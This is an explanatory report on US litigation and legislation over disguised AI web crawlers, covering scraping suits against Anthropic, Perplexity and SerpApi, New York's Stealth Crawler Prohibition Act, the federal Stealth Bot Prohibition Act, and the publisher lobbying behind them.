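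Reddit is now making this claim against Anthropic in a California state court, along with four others. Reddit alleges 100,000 bot visits, according to *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026). Bidder's Edge sent eBay that many in a day, when websites were far smaller. Reddit has more than 100 million users a day, so it will need evidence that Anthropic's visits were unusually burdensome.

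### Terms of service

Many sites prohibit scraping in their terms of service, and a site can enforce those terms as a contract without proving damage to its servers, but only against someone who agreed to them. People who create an account usually click a button to accept the terms, while a bot reading a free article may never be shown them. In January 2024 a federal judge ruled against Meta in its suit against the data company Bright Data over the scraping of Facebook and Instagram, because Meta's terms did not bar Bright Data from collecting public data while logged out.

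Federal copyright law creates a second problem because it preempts, or overrides, state-law claims that protect essentially the same rights. Under the two-part test Rijo describes, a court asks whether the material is the kind of work copyright covers, and then whether the state-law right is equivalent to one of copyright's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies. To avoid preemption, a claim needs an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim.

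X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued Bright Data, which sells scraped data and access to residential proxies. X's users own the copyright in their posts and give X only a license, so X couldn't sue for infringement and relied largely on its terms of service. Judge William Alsup dismissed the suit in May 2024. He reasoned that if X could forbid everyone to copy public posts, it would have a private copyright system without limits such as fair use. He also found that X hadn't plausibly alleged harm to its servers, so the trespass claim failed too. Later that year he let X try again with claims about strain on its servers, but not with those about copying and selling posts.

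Unlike X, a newspaper usually owns its articles or has strong rights to them, so it has a copyright claim. But that doesn't save its contract claim, because a term that bans copying its articles is very close to what copyright already provides.

Reddit has done better so far by focusing on how Anthropic got the material. Anthropic argued that the suit was about copyright and moved it to federal court in July 2025, but Judge Trina Thompson sent it back to state court in March 2026. Rijo reports that she found Reddit's claims involved elements beyond those of a copyright claim, including its limits on how and why visitors may enter, the strain on its servers, its privacy promises to users, and misrepresentations by Anthropic. Misrepresentation matters most for disguised bots, because copyright law has no rule against lying about who you are.

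However, Thompson was deciding only which court should hear the case. Federal judges resolve doubts against the party that moved a suit out of state court, which here was Anthropic. She wrote that Reddit's user agreement binds Anthropic, but she relied on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic hasn't yet had to answer. Anthropic's lawyer agreed at the hearing that the user agreement allows bots onto the site but prohibits scraping. On that reading, a site needs to know whether a visitor is a bot and what the bot is doing.

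### Getting around technical barriers

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits circumventing a "technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of encryption and other copy protection. The section also has a separate rule for people who supply circumvention tools. Courts can award $200 to $2,500 for each violation, so the total can be large for a bot that takes thousands of pages.

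Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and PCMag, argued that OpenAI violated section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by ignoring its robots.txt files. Judge Sidney Stein rejected this argument on 15 December 2025 because robots.txt doesn't control access to a site. He compared it to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The ruling was the first of its kind in an AI copyright case, according to Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025).

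Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, a system that uses CAPTCHAs and small tests run in the browser to keep automated visitors out. SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results, gets past it. Google and Reddit both sued SerpApi, and the two cases have gone differently.

Google sued SerpApi on 19 December 2025, claiming that the company had circumvented SearchGuard and sold a service for doing so, according to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy*. A federal judge in California dismissed both claims on 20 July 2026. Section 1201 protects only copyrighted works, and many search results contain no copyrighted material, so the judge permanently dismissed the claims over those results, according to Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed*. Google could try again over results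 that include copyrighted material, such as licensed images, if it alleged that the copyright owners had authorized SearchGuard to protect that material.

Google filed a new complaint, and in August SerpApi (2026) asked the court to dismiss that one too, arguing that Google had neither quoted nor disclosed the agreements that supposedly gave it this authority.

Reddit sued in New York in October 2025 over Reddit posts that appear in Google's results. Reddit (2025) accused Perplexity of being a SerpApi customer and getting Reddit's data through it. At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer allowed most of the section 1201 claims to go ahead, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reported.

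SerpApi and Perplexity argued that SearchGuard can't "control access" to results that any person can read. Engelmayer disagreed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary of the case, says he compared SearchGuard to a facial recognition system that opens a house door only for residents. A page can therefore be public for people but closed to bots, at least under section 1201, whereas under hiQ's reading of the CFAA a public page is open to both.

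Reddit also alleged that SerpApi used proxies and fake user-agent strings to get through, and Engelmayer accepted that this could be circumvention. He let the claim against Perplexity proceed because Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity set the parameters and ran the searches itself, so an AI company can't necessarily avoid liability by hiring someone else to run the disguised bot. According to Loeb & Loeb, Reddit succeeded where Google had failed because Reddit described specific terms in its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorized access.

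Reddit's state-law claims did worse. Engelmayer dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims because he thought they were essentially about copying, and he didn't accept circumvention as an extra element. Four months earlier, Thompson had found that copyright law didn't preempt the same two kinds of claim in Reddit's suit against Anthropic. The complaints differ, but a publisher would have trouble predicting how the next judge would rule.

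In December Reddit's claims against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian scraping company, also largely survived. Koenig (2026) reported in *Legit Purpose, Int'l Home Can't Stop Reddit Scraping Claims* that the judge did not excuse Oxylabs for being based abroad or for also offering its services for legitimate purposes. These are all early rulings, in which the judge assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so Reddit still has to prove its account.

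Section 1201 looks like the best of the existing routes for a news publisher. A publisher that owns its articles and runs its own bot detection avoids both of Google's problems. But Section 1201 requires a barrier, and it is unclear how strong that barrier has to be. A firewall rule that blocks GPTBot by name does withhold the page, but it may be too easy to evade to count. A small paper with no bot detection has no barrier for a scraper to circumvent.

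### What the Federal Trade Commission could do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" under section 5 of the law that created it. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they do.

A bot that identifies itself as Chrome is certainly misleading, and the deception is material because the site might have blocked the bot under its real name. However, it misleads a company's server rather than a consumer. The FTC has treated small businesses as consumers in some cases, typically when someone sold them something under false pretenses, but it would have to stretch that idea to cover a publisher that sent a web page to a disguised bot. The FTC could also call the practice unfair if it showed substantial injury to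 consumers that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere don't outweigh.

The FTC would have an easier case against a company that made false promises about its bots. If an AI company publicly said it respected robots.txt while secretly running a second crawler that didn't, the statement could be deceptive. But a company can avoid that risk by not promising to follow robots.txt, as OpenAI now does for ChatGPT-User.

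A rule the FTC adopted in 2024 also prohibits falsely posing as a business in a way that matters to the person deceived. The FTC wrote it with scammers in mind, such as callers who pretend to be from a bank, but the wording seems broad enough to cover a scraper that poses as Google's crawler. It wouldn't cover a bot that poses as an anonymous reader.

The remedies are uneven too. Someone who breaks the impersonation rule can owe more than $50,000 per violation. For a first offense under the general ban on deception, the FTC usually gets an order to stop, and the company faces penalties only if it disobeys. Publishers can't sue under section 5 themselves, so they would have to persuade the agency to act. To address bots that buy up event tickets, Congress passed a specific law in 2016.

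### The gap the bill would fill

Suppose a bot takes 200 free articles from a local newspaper over a week. It sends Chrome's user-agent string, uses home internet connections, and never logs in. The newspaper has a robots.txt file but no bot detection. Under the cases so far, the newspaper would struggle to show an access restriction under the CFAA, damage for trespass, an agreement for a contract claim, or a technical barrier under section 1201. It might have a copyright claim if it could identify who took the articles, but the bot's disguise would add little to that claim.

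The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act would make it a violation for a bot to disguise itself. A site wouldn't need to own the scraped material or show that the bot had slowed its server, so the law would also help sites that publish mostly facts, such as prices and listings. Bots would have to disclose their purpose as well as their identity, which none of the older laws requires. This matters for sites that, like Reddit, allow some uses and forbid others.

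The bill would overlap considerably with existing law at better-defended sites. A scraper that fakes its user-agent string to get past a CAPTCHA may already violate section 1201, and one that breaks into subscriber accounts may violate the CFAA. The FTC can probably already pursue some scrapers that pose as Googlebot. In these cases, the bill would mainly spare the government from having to argue that an older law applies.

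The bill would less clearly have helped Amazon. A disclosure rule addresses Amazon's complaint that Comet posed as Chrome, but someone still has to be responsible for the disclosure. The Ninth Circuit decided that the customer, not Perplexity, was visiting the store. Unless the bill treats the company behind an agent as the agent's operator, that company could make the same argument again.

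## The New York act and the House bill, June to October 2026

In 2025 the News/Media Alliance took publishing executives to Washington on its annual lobbying trip to ask Congress to protect their content and make sure AI companies paid for it. Danielle Coffey told Digiday that the conversations there inspired the proposal to make bots identify themselves, a "bad bots bill" that would give lawmakers something tangible to support. New York's legislature was the first to pass such a bill.

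### What the New York act requires

State Senator Michael Gianaris introduced the New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act on 16 April 2026, and Assemblymember Otis sponsored a companion bill. The Senate passed the act 60–1 on 2 June and the Assembly passed it three days later, according to PPC Land's *New York passes bill forcing AI crawlers to identify themselves* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), as amended, protects only news outlets. To qualify, an outlet must do the kind of public-information work that newspapers, broadcasters and magazines do, and spend substantially on original content. It must also publish or update something at least once a month, have a process for correcting errors, and have at least 1,000 monthly users, viewers, listeners or subscribers in New York. An online shop wouldn't qualify, but most local papers in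 the state would, and so would a newspaper in Ohio or London with enough New York readers.

A crawler's operator can't see how many New Yorkers read a site, so it may not know which sites the act covers. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, complained in a letter to the Assembly's leaders the day before the vote that an operator could be liable without knowing it had visited a covered site. The safe course would be to disclose to every site that might publish news, which would give the act effects well outside New York.

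The crawler has to make its disclosures before or during its visit. Its user-agent string must give the software's name and version and the company behind it. GPTBot's string already includes a name and version number. It ends with a link to OpenAI's page about the bot, and a court might accept that link as naming the company.

The crawler must also disclose "all uses and purposes" that the content could be used for, in a format the publisher can access. The act doesn't specify the format. NetChoice calls this requirement unprecedented and unworkable at scale. It has a point about the word "could", which covers uses the operator doesn't plan, such as training a model on a page fetched for a search index. But listing the planned uses on a public page is a small burden for a company that can run a crawler.

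The definition of a crawler covers any software that accesses a website. Its examples include "client" and "user agent", which are technical terms for browsers as well as bots. Read literally, the definition includes Chrome even when a person is using it, and Chrome doesn't disclose why that person wants the page.

Human readers are probably safe anyway, because a missing disclosure alone does not violate the act. It prohibits an operator from deploying a stealth crawler in a way that would damage, impair or burden a news outlet's operation, or otherwise cause economic harm. One person reading an article does none of this. A disguised bot that takes a few articles a day may not either, unless a lost license fee counts as economic harm, which the act does not define.

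### Who could sue under the New York act

Gianaris's original bill, as printed by the New York State Senate on 16 April, let publishers sue to stop a crawler and to recover their actual losses or $10,000 per violation, whichever was greater, plus attorneys' fees. If each page counted as a violation, a bot that took 200 articles could have cost its operator $2 million.

The companion bill that Otis sponsored, the New York State Assembly's *New York Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act* (2026), appeared on 8 May. It dropped that right and gave enforcement to the state attorney general instead. The amended Senate version, which FastDemocracy's bill log *S 9934* (2026) dates to 12 May, contains the same enforcement section.

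The attorney general could ask a court to stop an operator and could seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation, without proving that anyone had been injured. This is in tension with the requirement that the crawler's use "would" cause harm. The most natural reading is that the attorney general must show a harmful kind of conduct but doesn't need to find a publisher that can document its losses.

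Some accounts of the act seem to describe the April version. TollBit's *New federal bill could help websites take control of their content back* (2026) says New York gave news organizations a private right of action, which would let them sue without waiting for the government. The final text contains no such provision. NetChoice's letter addresses the amended bill but still warns of a "plaintiff-friendly" standard, although the act provides for only one plaintiff, the attorney general.

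Publishers did keep a way to find out who is behind a crawler. Before suing, a publisher can ask a court clerk for a subpoena to a service provider, meaning a company that carries or routes internet traffic. The provider must then preserve relevant evidence and give the publisher any identifying information it has about the suspected violator. New York law ordinarily requires a judge's order for disclosure before a lawsuit, but here the clerk would have to sign the subpoena. NetChoice objects that publishers could get these subpoenas without presenting evidence, and the text does seem to allow that, since it doesn't require the clerk to ask for any.

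A publisher that learned the operator's name could pass it to the attorney general or use it to bring a copyright suit. But the subpoena can reveal only what is in the provider's records. If the bot used a residential proxy, the internet provider would name the household whose connection the bot had used, and the people living there might know nothing about it. The publisher would then have to identify the proxy service, and then its customer.

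The act lists AI agents among its examples of crawlers, and its prohibition applies to whoever "deploys" one. NetChoice notes that this wording leaves unclear who is responsible when an agent acts at a customer's direction. Perplexity won its appeal against Amazon on a similar question.

### Governor Hochul's decision

The act needs Governor Kathy Hochul's approval to become law, so headlines such as Bloomberg Government's *New York Becomes First State to Ban Bots That Scrape News Sites* were premature. Hochul had not signed it by 3 August, when *EFF Joins 18 Civil Rights Organizations Calling on Governor Hochul to Reject* (Alajaji and Noble, 2026) announced a joint letter asking her to veto it.

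It is unclear whether Hochul has acted on it since. If she has not, her deadline should be the end of the year, the date WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) gives for a data center bill from the same session.

A six-month wait is normal in Albany. The governor has only days to decide once a bill formally arrives, but the legislature usually holds bills until the governor asks for them. Clark (2026), in *Full list*, a newsletter on state politics, reports that Hochul asked for 61 bills in November and had signed 40 and vetoed 21 by the 23rd.

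One of those vetoes suggests that Hochul could veto the crawler act despite its 60–1 vote. Lawmakers had also voted almost unanimously for a bill requiring generative AI systems to warn users that the output may be inaccurate. Trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other technology companies lobbied against it. Hochul rejected it as inflexible and possibly unconstitutional, because it would have applied even to artistic content that nobody expects to be factual.

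NetChoice makes a similar complaint about the crawler act, which covers price comparison tools, security scanners and archives as well as AI scrapers. But an archive could comply with the act by disclosing who runs its crawler and why, while companies had no way to exempt a work of fiction from the warning bill.

Hochul could also sign the act on condition that lawmakers amend it next year. Clark counts at least five such deals in the November batch. The "all uses and purposes" clause would be an obvious one to renegotiate.

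If Hochul signs the act, it takes effect 90 days later, so if she signed on 31 December, it would take effect at the end of March 2027. Congress could still override it. PPC Land notes that in March 2026 the White House called on Congress to preempt state AI regulation, though its proposal didn't specifically address web crawling.

### The House bill

Representative Laurel Lee, a Florida Republican, introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9915. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, and Gus Bilirakis, another Florida Republican, were the original cosponsors. The House referred the bill to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, which oversees the FTC.

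The bill would apply New York's central requirement, disclosure of identity and purpose, to bots visiting any kind of website. It would also prohibit intentionally disguising a bot as a human user for generative AI, a practice the New York act does not separately address.

Lee presented the bill as a transparency measure for website operators who don't know who is visiting them. Bilirakis complained more broadly that AI bots scrape journalism and profit from it without permission or compensation. The bill wouldn't require either, so a bot that gave its real name and purpose could keep taking articles until the site blocked it.

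*Rep. Laurel Lee Introduces Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act to Increase Transparency* (2026), from Lee's office, lists 13 supporters. Twelve are media companies or their trade association, including The New York Times, News Corp, Condé Nast and the conservative broadcaster Newsmax. The other is Reddit, which has spent heavily on suing scrapers and would probably get no protection from New York's act.

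*Reps. Foushee, Lee, Bilirakis Introduce Bipartisan Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists two more supporters, ASCRL and Bria. ASCRL collects licensing money for photographers and illustrators. Bria develops AI models, and its strategy chief, Vered Horesh, asked for the rule to apply to Bria itself, adding that "companies that scrape in the dark have something to hide". Bria also has a commercial reason to support the bill, because it trains its image models on licensed pictures and would gain if covert scraping became riskier for its competitors. Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, or any other large AI developer.

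Publishers backed Lee's bill faster than members of Congress did. In mid-August the News/Media Alliance's *Stealth Bot Prohibition Act Resource Center* still listed only Lee, Foushee and Bilirakis. It is unclear how many cosponsors have joined since. *300 publishers take their fight against AI stealth bots to Congress* (Stan, 2026) reported that the bill was still with the committee on 30 September.

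The resource center gives publishers talking points, social media posts and a sample editorial called "Stop the Bad Bots to Save the News". Newspapers can run the editorial under Coffey's name or adapt it as their own. The San Saba News op-ed, which includes the unsourced figure for a "multibillion-dollar" resale market, has nearly the same title and probably comes from this template. Similar editorials in many local papers are therefore weak evidence that each paper has measured its own bot problem.

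### The Alliance's part in drafting both measures

The Alliance has been open about its role in New York. FeedBagel's *New York Senate Passes First-of-its-Kind Bill Requiring Bot Transparency for News Sites*, a summary of the Alliance's announcement, credits the Alliance and the New York News Publishers Association with leading the effort to "draft and promote" the bill. TollBit, an ally in the campaign, gives the same account.

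The evidence for the House bill is less direct. Coffey told Digiday that the 2025 meetings inspired it, but that doesn't establish who wrote the text. One clue is that the House bill defines a stealth bot by its lack of "prior disclosure of its identity and purpose", a phrase that also appears in Gianaris's April version but not in the amended one. The House bill and the April version also use nearly the same list of tools, from spiders and fetchers to AI agents.

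Whoever drafted the House bill almost certainly worked from the original New York text or from a common source. The Alliance is the most likely link, but congressional staff also borrow from state bills on their own. The House bill omits the publishers' right to sue, which was also in the April version.

Legislators in Missouri, Nebraska, Tennessee, Texas and Utah have also proposed AI transparency bills. According to Stan, the House bill leaves rights and remedies under other federal and state laws intact, although the News/Media Alliance promotes it as a way to replace the various state bills with one national standard. If Hochul signed the New York act and Congress passed the House bill, a crawler's operator would have to comply with both.

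### The September visit to Washington

In late September the Alliance brought more than 300 publishing executives to Washington to lobby for the bill. The group included Roger Lynch of Condé Nast, Mike Reed of USA Today Co. and Alan Fisco of The Seattle Times. The executives met senators, House members and their staff. The Alliance and America's Newspapers, another trade group, also held a day of events for publishers and lawmakers.

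The visit was about twice the size of the 2025 one and a day longer. Coffey told Digiday that such trips work because the executives often have deep ties to the communities the lawmakers represent.

The publishers had also narrowed their request, from protection and payment in 2025 to mainly disclosure. Reed still said that publishers deserve "fair compensation" when their work contributes to AI products. Disclosure is easier to ask of Congress because lawmakers don't have to decide what an article is worth or whether AI training is fair use.

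It also leaves much of the dispute unresolved. David Buttle of the publisher coalition SPUR told Digiday that AI companies use publishers' work without fair payment in two other ways. Some bots ignore robots.txt, and Google ties the use of pages in search to their use in AI, so publishers feel they can't refuse. Googlebot already identifies itself, and a more detailed statement of its purposes wouldn't let a publisher stay in search while refusing AI use.

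The lobbying reached both chambers, and Wicker and Luján introduced the Senate bill seven weeks later.

### The New York act and the House bill compared

The maximum penalties are hard to compare because New York's accrues daily and the House bill's does not. Suppose a disguised bot takes 200 articles over seven days. If a New York court treated this as one continuing violation, the operator would owe at most $105,000. Under the House bill, the maximum would be $53,000 if the whole week counted as one violation, but $10.6 million if each article counted as a separate one.

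| | New York act (S9934A) | House bill (H.R. 9915) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | News outlets with at least 1,000 monthly users in New York that meet the act's other conditions | Websites, digital platforms and online services of any kind |
| Who may sue | The state attorney general; publishers can only obtain a subpoena to identify an operator | The FTC, and state attorneys general on behalf of their residents |
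| Maximum civil penalty | $15,000 a day for each violation | $53,000 per violation, adjusted each year for inflation |

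## The Senate introduction of 18 November 2026 and the 131 organizations

Wicker and Luján introduced the Senate bill two weeks after the midterm elections, and the News/Media Alliance announced its letter of support the same afternoon. Collecting signatures from 131 organizations takes longer than an afternoon, so the Alliance must have known about the bill and started asking well before it was public.

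Wicker's office titled its announcement "Senators Wicker and Lujan Introduce Legislation to Block Exploitative Bots & Protect Intellectual Property". According to the opening sentence, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill would "confront the illegal and deceptive use of internet bots" that threaten Americans' intellectual property.

That description is rather generous. The bill would require bots to identify themselves but leave websites to block them. The word "illegal" is also doubtful, since much disguised scraping breaks no clear law today, which is the main reason to want a new one.

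The Alliance prefers to call the bill "transparency legislation", as Representative Lee did in July. The choice of words could affect which committee receives the bill, as well as its publicity, because the Senate sends a bill to the committee that handles its main subject. The Judiciary Committee handles intellectual property, and neither sponsor sits on it. Both sit on the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which handles consumer protection and the FTC. A disclosure rule that the FTC enforces should go to Commerce, regardless of the wording of Wicker's headline. No other senator is known to have cosponsored the bill so far.

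### What the sponsors had done before

Wicker and Luján had already worked together on a broader AI bill. In November 2023, they and four other Commerce Committee members introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, described in the Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023). It would have required large internet platforms to tell users when generative AI had created content. Companies using AI in the most critical applications would have had to assess the risks in detail and certify that they met federal standards.

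The two senators gave different reasons for supporting the bill. Luján wanted "transparency requirements and corporate accountability", while Wicker praised a "light-touch framework" that wouldn't crush a promising technology. A rule that bots must identify themselves can satisfy both. It imposes a duty on AI companies without requiring them to get a government license or submit their models for testing, and they can still scrape any site that allows it.

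The stealth bot bill also resembles the platform rule in the 2023 bill, which would have required disclosure to people viewing machine-generated content. The stealth bot bill would require disclosure to websites when a bot is accessing their content.

The other bill both senators sponsored was the Fans First Act, which dealt with concert tickets. It aimed to make ticket sales more transparent and punish illegal sales practices, according to the Office of Sen. Ben Ray Luján's *Luján and Colleagues Introduce Bill to Reform Live Event Ticketing System*. Luján has a separate bill with the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn against bots that buy up tickets, so he has the longer record on bots.

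Wicker's previous AI bill was much narrower. *Wicker, Welch, Hageman Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Examine Use of AI Speech-to-Text* (Office of Sen. Peter Welch, 2026) describes a task force of judicial experts that would study how federal courts use AI to transcribe speech. Wicker's committee positions probably matter more to the publishers than his record on AI. He used to chair the Commerce Committee and now chairs the Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's version of the annual defense bill.

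### What the letter asks for

The letter thanks Wicker and Luján for their leadership and calls on the other 98 senators to cosponsor the bill. The request is modest, since cosponsors don't promise to do anything. But Senate leaders take a long list of cosponsors from both parties as a sign that a bill won't take up much floor time or cause a fight.

The News/Media Alliance has been making the same request in the House since July. On its campaign page, it tells publishers that support from a lawmaker's own local papers "will help build momentum", and state associations have passed the message along. WNA's *Support the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act* (2026), an appeal from a state newspaper association to its members, says that every call and email adds weight and sends readers to the Alliance's page for talking points. Many of the signatories probably do have a bot problem, but the Alliance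 is also very good at reaching them, so it is hard to tell how much of the support is spontaneous.

The Alliance supports the bill partly because of the load that bots put on publishers' websites. Danielle Coffey said in July that publishers were "drowning in bot traffic" that made it harder to serve readers, and that technical tools couldn't stop operators who disguise themselves. The Alliance's other main reason is that AI companies take articles without paying, and publishers want to be able to refuse.

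Coffey has also made a national security argument. She told AdExchanger that many of the bots come from Russia and China, and that their operators can search the collected news for patterns and train their own AI systems on it. Many bots may well come from there, but this is a strange argument for this bill, because a Russian operator who hides behind hijacked home connections is very unlikely to start filing honest disclosures because of an American law. The argument might still persuade senators who don't care much about newspapers.

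### The organizations behind the bill

In its summary of the letter, the News/Media Alliance describes the signatories as news publishers "of all sizes and types", content industries, "tech and more", from "dozens of US states and countries". The last phrase does not specify how many are states and how many are countries. Each signatory counts once among the 131, whether it is a publishing group with hundreds of papers or a single small paper, so the total is a poor measure of what share of the industry signed.

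The organizations that endorsed the House bill in July give a better idea of who is behind the campaign. The table sorts the supporters named in a release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office. It includes the Society of Composers & Lyricists, which praised the bill in the release but is not on the formal list.

| Kind | Supporters of the House bill in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Newspapers | News Corp, The New York Times, USA TODAY Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, Tampa Bay Times |
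| Magazines and online publishers | Condé Nast, Hearst Magazines, Vox Media, Axel Springer US |
| Broadcasting | Newsmax |
| Images and music | ASCRL, Society of Composers & Lyricists |
| Technology | Reddit, Bria |
| Trade association | News/Media Alliance |

The 12 media supporters, including their trade association, are all based in the United States or signed through an American branch. The largest are News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal; The New York Times; and USA TODAY Co., the country's biggest newspaper chain.

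The November letter has eight times as many signatories, and the Alliance says some are from abroad. Foreign publishers would be a new addition. They have a good reason to sign, because most of the big AI developers are American and an American rule would also bind those companies when their bots visit a London newspaper's website.

The musicians and photographers broaden the coalition but say much the same about the bill as the publishers. Ashley Irwin, the composers' president, wants songwriters to know when AI systems are accessing their work. James Silverberg of ASCRL calls transparency "the foundation of any effective licensing market".

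Among the technology companies that support the bill, Reddit sells access to its users' posts and Bria pays for the pictures it trains on. TollBit, which also supports the campaign, sells publishers a way to charge bots. All three do better if AI companies pay for content, so their support shows that the part of the industry that already buys, sells or meters content wants the bill, not that the technology industry in general does.

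### Where the large AI developers stand

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other large AI developers were not among the House bill's supporters in July, and they don't appear to have taken a public position on the Senate bill either.

The companies' silence is easy to understand, because a company that argues publicly against making bots identify themselves will look as though it has something to hide, and it can leave the argument to a trade association. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, made that argument in New York.

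The bill would also affect some developers more than others. OpenAI's and Anthropic's main bots already state their names, so the companies would mostly have to add a statement of purpose. Meta might have to change more. Press Gazette's *Publisher coalition urges tech giant AI assistants to respect blocks* quotes David Buttle as saying that Meta's AI assistant, Muse, sends much of its traffic through a headless browser, which is a real browser that software runs without a visible window. Publishers then can't tell whether the visitor is Muse or a person. Buttle's coalition, SPUR, includes the BBC, the Guardian's publisher and the Associated Press. The university tests in the fall of 2026 suggest that xAI would have to change even more than Meta.

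Unlike the Alliance, SPUR has written directly to Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Perplexity. It asks whether their assistants will respect publishers' blocks and by when, or, if not, why they continue to ignore them. According to SPUR, all five companies say in their documentation that an assistant may bypass robots.txt because a person triggered the request. Anthropic says its equivalent bot, Claude-User, obeys the file.

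SPUR wants AI systems to identify themselves and their operators, as the bill would require. It also wants them to obey robots.txt, which identification alone wouldn't make them do. SPUR is therefore asking for more than the Alliance is, but companies are free to refuse its requests.

### The licensing interest

The Alliance is open about wanting publishers to get paid. On its campaign page, it calls the bill "the first step towards a healthy, well-functioning marketplace for news content". The op-ed in the San Saba News expresses hope that AI companies will come to treat content as an input worth paying for, like energy and chips. The Alliance also lists an AI Licensing Program among its member services, so it has a direct interest in that market.

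The bill could affect what AI companies pay publishers to license articles, though it doesn't mention a price. By TollBit's figures, a disguised scraping service will deliver 1,000 news articles from behind a publisher's defenses for at most $22.50. An AI company that cares only about cost and sees no legal risk won't pay the publisher more than that to license them, however much they cost to write.

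The House bill's maximum penalty is $53,000 per violation. If the whole order counted as one violation and the company thought it had a one-in-1,000 chance of paying the maximum, its expected penalty would be $53. Scraping would then cost $75.50, and the publisher could ask for more than three times as much as it could without the penalty. If each article counted as a separate violation, with the same odds for each, the expected penalty would be $53,000, and the company would have a strong reason to ask about a license.

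The odds in this example are invented, and the real ones could be far lower. But the example shows why publishers might badly want the bill even if they expect the government to bring few cases. They need AI companies to believe covert scraping has become expensive, and a well-known company with lawyers and shareholders may reach that conclusion fairly quickly.

The price also depends on what the company would lose without the articles. If the San Saba News refuses to let an AI system read its report on the Texas state budget, the system can read fifty others. The paper may be the only source on a San Saba council meeting, but few people ask a chatbot about that. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal publish more that isn't available elsewhere. So most of the new licensing money would probably go to large publishers, unless small ones sell their articles together, which is presumably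 the purpose of a collective program.

Many of the large organizations already have licensing deals with AI companies to protect. At least seven of the July supporters had sold AI companies the right to use their content before the House bill existed. News Corp, Condé Nast, Hearst, Vox Media and Axel Springer all have deals with OpenAI, The New York Times has one with Amazon, and Reddit has them with Google and OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal valued News Corp's deal at more than $250 million over five years. When such a deal comes up for renewal, the AI company will be able to compare its price with what a scraping service charges for the same pages.

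Disclosure would also help publishers collect what they are owed under existing deals. Press Gazette mentions that Reach, a large British newspaper group, has a usage-based agreement with Amazon that covers its Nova model and Alexa assistant. Under such a deal, the publisher needs some idea of how often its articles are used. If a licensed company also bought pages from a vendor whose bots posed as Chrome, the publisher could not spot those visits in its own records. Nothing suggests that Amazon does this, but Reach would have trouble finding out if it did.

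A statement of purpose could also be worth money to publishers. A publisher that knows which visits are for training and which are for answering a user's question can charge separately for each, or sell access for one purpose and refuse it for the other.

The bill would do nothing about articles that AI companies have already collected, and the big companies' training crawlers mostly identify themselves anyway. It would help publishers most with retrieval, where AI systems need today's news and disguised bots are most common.

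### The end of the current Congress

Wicker and Luján introduced their bill on 18 November 2026, which left only 46 days, including Thanksgiving and Christmas, for it to pass both chambers. A Congress lasts two years, and bills that haven't passed both chambers by the end of it lapse. The next Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

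To become law in that time, the bill would have to pass the Senate and the House in the same words, and the president would have to sign it. The House bill was still in committee at the end of September. The quickest way through the Senate is unanimous consent, where a bill passes without a recorded vote if no senator objects. Civil liberties groups are already attacking the bill, so a senator could easily object.

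Congress has passed a bot bill late in a session before. In 2016 the Senate passed the law against ticket-buying bots by unanimous consent on 30 November, the House followed a week later, and President Obama signed it in mid-December. But that bill had been pending since July, and the Commerce Committee had already approved it. Few people were willing to defend ticket scalpers, whereas web crawlers have many respectable users.

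The sponsors' 2023 bill is a more typical case. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed the following January.

When time is short, Congress often attaches small bills to a large one that has to pass. At the end of the year, that is usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan push to add restrictions on AI chip exports to this year's version, with language from four bills. Nobody appears to have proposed adding the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act.

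Wicker would be the most likely senator to add the bill to the defense bill, because as chairman of the Armed Services Committee he has a large say in what goes into it. He could cite Coffey's remarks about Russia and China as a reason. However, negotiators usually accept an unrelated measure only if both parties' leaders on the responsible committees in both chambers agree. Getting that agreement in a few weeks would be hard for a bill this new. A scandal at Nvidia had strengthened the case for the chip restrictions, and both parties' leaders in the House supported them, so they had much higher priority. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) likewise names chip exports as the AI subject on which Congress might act before January.

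The sponsors probably never planned to pass the bill this year. Introducing it in November gave their colleagues a text to consider, critics time to respond, and the Alliance a bill to collect cosponsors for. If the bill lapses, its sponsors can reintroduce the same text in January, but it will get a new number and cosponsors will have to sign up again. Luján and Blackburn reintroduced his ticket-bot bill this way in early 2025.

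### What the Democratic majorities change

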